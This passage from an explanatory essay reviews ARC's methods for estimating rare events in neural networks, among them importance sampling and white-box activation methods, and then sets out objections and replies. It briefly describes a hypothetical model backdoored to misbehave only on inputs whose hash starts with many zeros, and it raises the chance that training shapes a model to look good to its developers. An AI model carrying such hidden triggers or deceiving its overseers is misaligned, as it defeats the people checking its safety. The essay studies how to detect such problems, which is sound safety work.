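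The best methods used importance sampling, which makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If a word that triggers the event normally appears in one input in a million, a researcher can include it in one input in ten and count each occurrence of the event as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. The researchers used gradients to choose which tokens to make more common.

The paper's best white-box method split each final-layer activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them across samples. This turns 100,000 samples into 10 billion artificial ones, which can be counted quickly with a sorting trick. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

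This is evidence that black-box methods performed better in small language models, but the comparison was not a strong test of white-box methods in general. The white-box method examined only the last layer, and importance sampling also used some internal information, namely gradients. A known weakness of importance sampling is that it needs to find inputs that cause the event. A model could be built to misbehave only when a cryptographic hash of its input starts with a long string of zeros, and no efficient search is likely to find such an input. It remains to be shown whether a white-box method would detect that kind of trigger in a trained language model.

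### Objections and replies

ARC accepts that some explanations of this kind may be impossible for people to read. It expects the explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language, to be as long as the network and perhaps to be just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to produce estimates. People could still test the explanation by checking whether those estimates are accurate, and could also use it to change a model. ARC has trained one small network to imitate another by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them, although this did not outperform ordinary training. Anyone who wants an understandable account of what a model's parts do would still need something else.

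Another objection is that the best results are for random networks, which have learned nothing. Cumulant propagation works because activations in a wide random network are nearly Gaussian, but a trained network may depend on the unusual patterns that the method drops. ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the starting point and the next step is to update the explanation as training changes the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

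The same account describes a problem from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. This is one reason ARC wants to follow the whole of training and record structure as it forms. Real inputs are also a problem because nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot. ARC proposes to learn about the inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the inputs to deceive anyone. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far.

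The most serious objection is that an estimate open to revision cannot guarantee safety. In the example of the catastrophe with three conditions, suppose that two always occur together and nobody has noticed. The true probability is then $10^{-12}$, a million times higher than the estimate but still too low for sampling to reveal the mistake. ARC replies that a thorough search for structure should make the conclusion robust, and that demanding a proof for a large network would leave us with no useful answer. This is a good reason to prefer an estimate to a vacuous bound, but it does not establish how thorough the search must be before a developer can rely on the result.
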